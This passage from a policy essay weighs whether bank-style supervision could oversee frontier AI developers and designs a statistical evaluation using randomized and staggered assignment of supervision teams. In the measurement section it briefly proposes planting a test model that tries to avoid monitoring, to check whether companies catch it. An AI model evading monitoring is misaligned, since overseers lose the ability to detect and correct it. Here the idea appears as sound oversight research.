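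Bennett thinks this gap favours supervision, because a supervisor can use judgement where a rule would need a number. That is a sound argument against fixed rules, but it doesn't show that the supervisor's judgement would be good. State and federal examiners graded the same banks differently despite decades of shared standards, and a developer could easily dispute a demand based on a contested test. Supervisors might instead grade how the company manages risk, which Bennett would have them do first, but that is the hardest part of a bank's rating to verify. On balance, this difference weakens the case considerably.

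Bank supervisors can learn from past bank failures. AI developers have had serious incidents but no catastrophe of the kind that supervisors would mainly exist to prevent, so a new supervisor would not know which warning signs matter. This also weakens the case for applying the bank evidence to AI developers. Near misses could partly fill the gap, but companies don't yet report them all. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI did not report one incident, involving the software library service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about another. The essay attributes this at least partly to uncertainty over what the law covers. The shortage of known failures is therefore a reason to give a supervisor strong powers to obtain information from the start, including the right to read internal incident logs, so that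 it does not have to rely on a company's interpretation of the law.

Supervision that works at banks may be too slow for AI developers. A developer may replace a model several times in the period that the New York Fed typically took to close one finding. PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption* reports that Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in May that Anthropic's Mythos model showed how fast AI can advance and why supervisors must keep up. She was talking about banks, but keeping up matters even more when supervising the company that built the model.

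AI development moves so fast that an annual inspection would be nearly useless, which favours a permanent team over occasional visits. Bennett also suggests automatic feeds from the developer's own monitoring systems. Neither the team nor the feeds would help if the agency took months to respond to a problem the team had noticed within a week. An AI supervisor would need authority to order a short pause immediately and argue about it afterwards. Without that authority, the speed of AI development gives us less reason to expect results like those at banks.

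The small number of frontier developers makes supervision affordable. Teams of twelve at six companies would total 72 people, plus specialists and managers. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could also be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more generally, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Assigning a supervision team to each firm fits that approach.

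But supervisors also learn by comparing firms, and an examiner can learn what is normal from fifty similar banks but not from five AI developers. The small number of developers therefore strengthens the practical case for supervision but weakens the evidence that it would work. Frontier developers most resemble the few giant banks that the natural experiments had to leave out.

### Choosing what to measure

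If a government sent supervisors into AI developers, it could find out whether they made a difference only if it planned the evaluation beforehand. Counting catastrophes wouldn't be enough, because they are too rare. Suppose each developer had a 5% chance of a serious accident every year and supervision halved it. Over ten years, three unsupervised developers would have an average of 1.5 accidents between them, and three supervised ones would have 0.75. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

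Researchers would need outcomes that are more common and still say something about risk:

| Outcome | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or changed releases | The planned date and safeguards, lodged before the supervisor responds, and what happened in the end | A shortage of computer chips can delay a release too, and good deterrence leaves nothing to delay |
| Time to fix a weakness | Days from notifying the developer until an outside tester confirms the repair | A developer can fix trivial problems quickly and leave the serious one |
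| Who finds an incident first | Whether the developer or supervisor found it, or a victim, journalist or outside researcher did | Incidents that nobody finds are missing from the record |

The share of incidents that insiders find before anyone is hurt would be a more useful measure than the total number, because better supervision should at first reveal more incidents, just as inspections raised the amount of bad loans that banks reported. Testers could also plant a known number of harmless problems, such as a test model that tries to avoid monitoring, and count how many the company catches and misses within a week.

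Repair times are hard to compare because a developer without supervisors has no supervisory findings to repair. The same outside testers would have to examine every developer, supervised or not, and give each a list of weaknesses of similar severity. The testers should not know which developers have supervisors, although they would probably find out in such a small industry.

Officials would also have to name the main outcome before the first team arrived. If supervision does nothing and they test three independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one will look like a success. A government that has just created an agency will be tempted to report whichever outcome does.

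### Six developers and twenty assignments

A fair trial would choose the supervised developers by lot. If officials draw three out of six, the number of possible groups is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

Suppose the main outcome is repair time. If supervision has no effect, each developer would take the same time with or without supervisors. Because the lot is equally likely to pick any of the 20 groups, the chance of picking the three fastest developers is 1 in 20. The smallest possible one-sided *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if supervision has no effect, is therefore 0.05.

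The trial can barely reach the usual standard of *p* = 0.05, and only with a perfect result. If the supervised developers come first, second and fourth, two of the 20 possible groups do at least as well by total rank, so *p* rises to 0.10. A two-sided test, which allows for supervision making things worse, can't give a *p* below 0.10. More data on each developer wouldn't change this limit, because it comes from the number of ways to choose the supervised group by lot.

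A real effect would also be easy to miss. Suppose repair times follow a normal distribution and supervision shortens them by one standard deviation, which would be a large effect in most fields. All three supervised developers would then have shorter repair times than all three others only about 26% of the time. For an 80% chance of that result, the effect would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations. A disappointing trial would therefore be very weak evidence against supervision.

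Officials could get a stronger test by staggering entry, sending a team to one developer each quarter, in random order, until all six had one. There are 6! = 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible *p*-value falls to about 0.001. Sending teams to two developers at a time gives 90 possible schedules and a minimum of about 0.011. At each stage, researchers would compare the developers that had just received a team with those still waiting, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole industry at once, such as a new law or a frightening incident. The plan is also easier to defend politically, because every developer ends up supervised.

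Staggering the start of supervision across developers has drawbacks. The effect has to appear within a quarter or two, but a new team may need that long to learn how the developer works. A developer that expects supervisors may start improving its practices before they arrive, which would shrink the measured difference. Wills wants supervisors to pass good practices from one developer to the next, which would shrink it too by helping developers that are still waiting. Officials would also have to choose the order at random, when they would naturally want to start with the company that worries them most.

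A compromise would be to pair developers of similar capability and randomly choose one from each pair for supervision. This makes the two groups more alike, but three pairs allow only 2³ = 8 possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 0.125, even if every supervised developer does better than its partner.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators in, and did so after serious incidents, so their experience can't be the first stage of such a trial. Researchers could still collect a baseline before any public supervisor exists. Repeating METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on the same terms each quarter would show how much the four companies in it change without supervisors.
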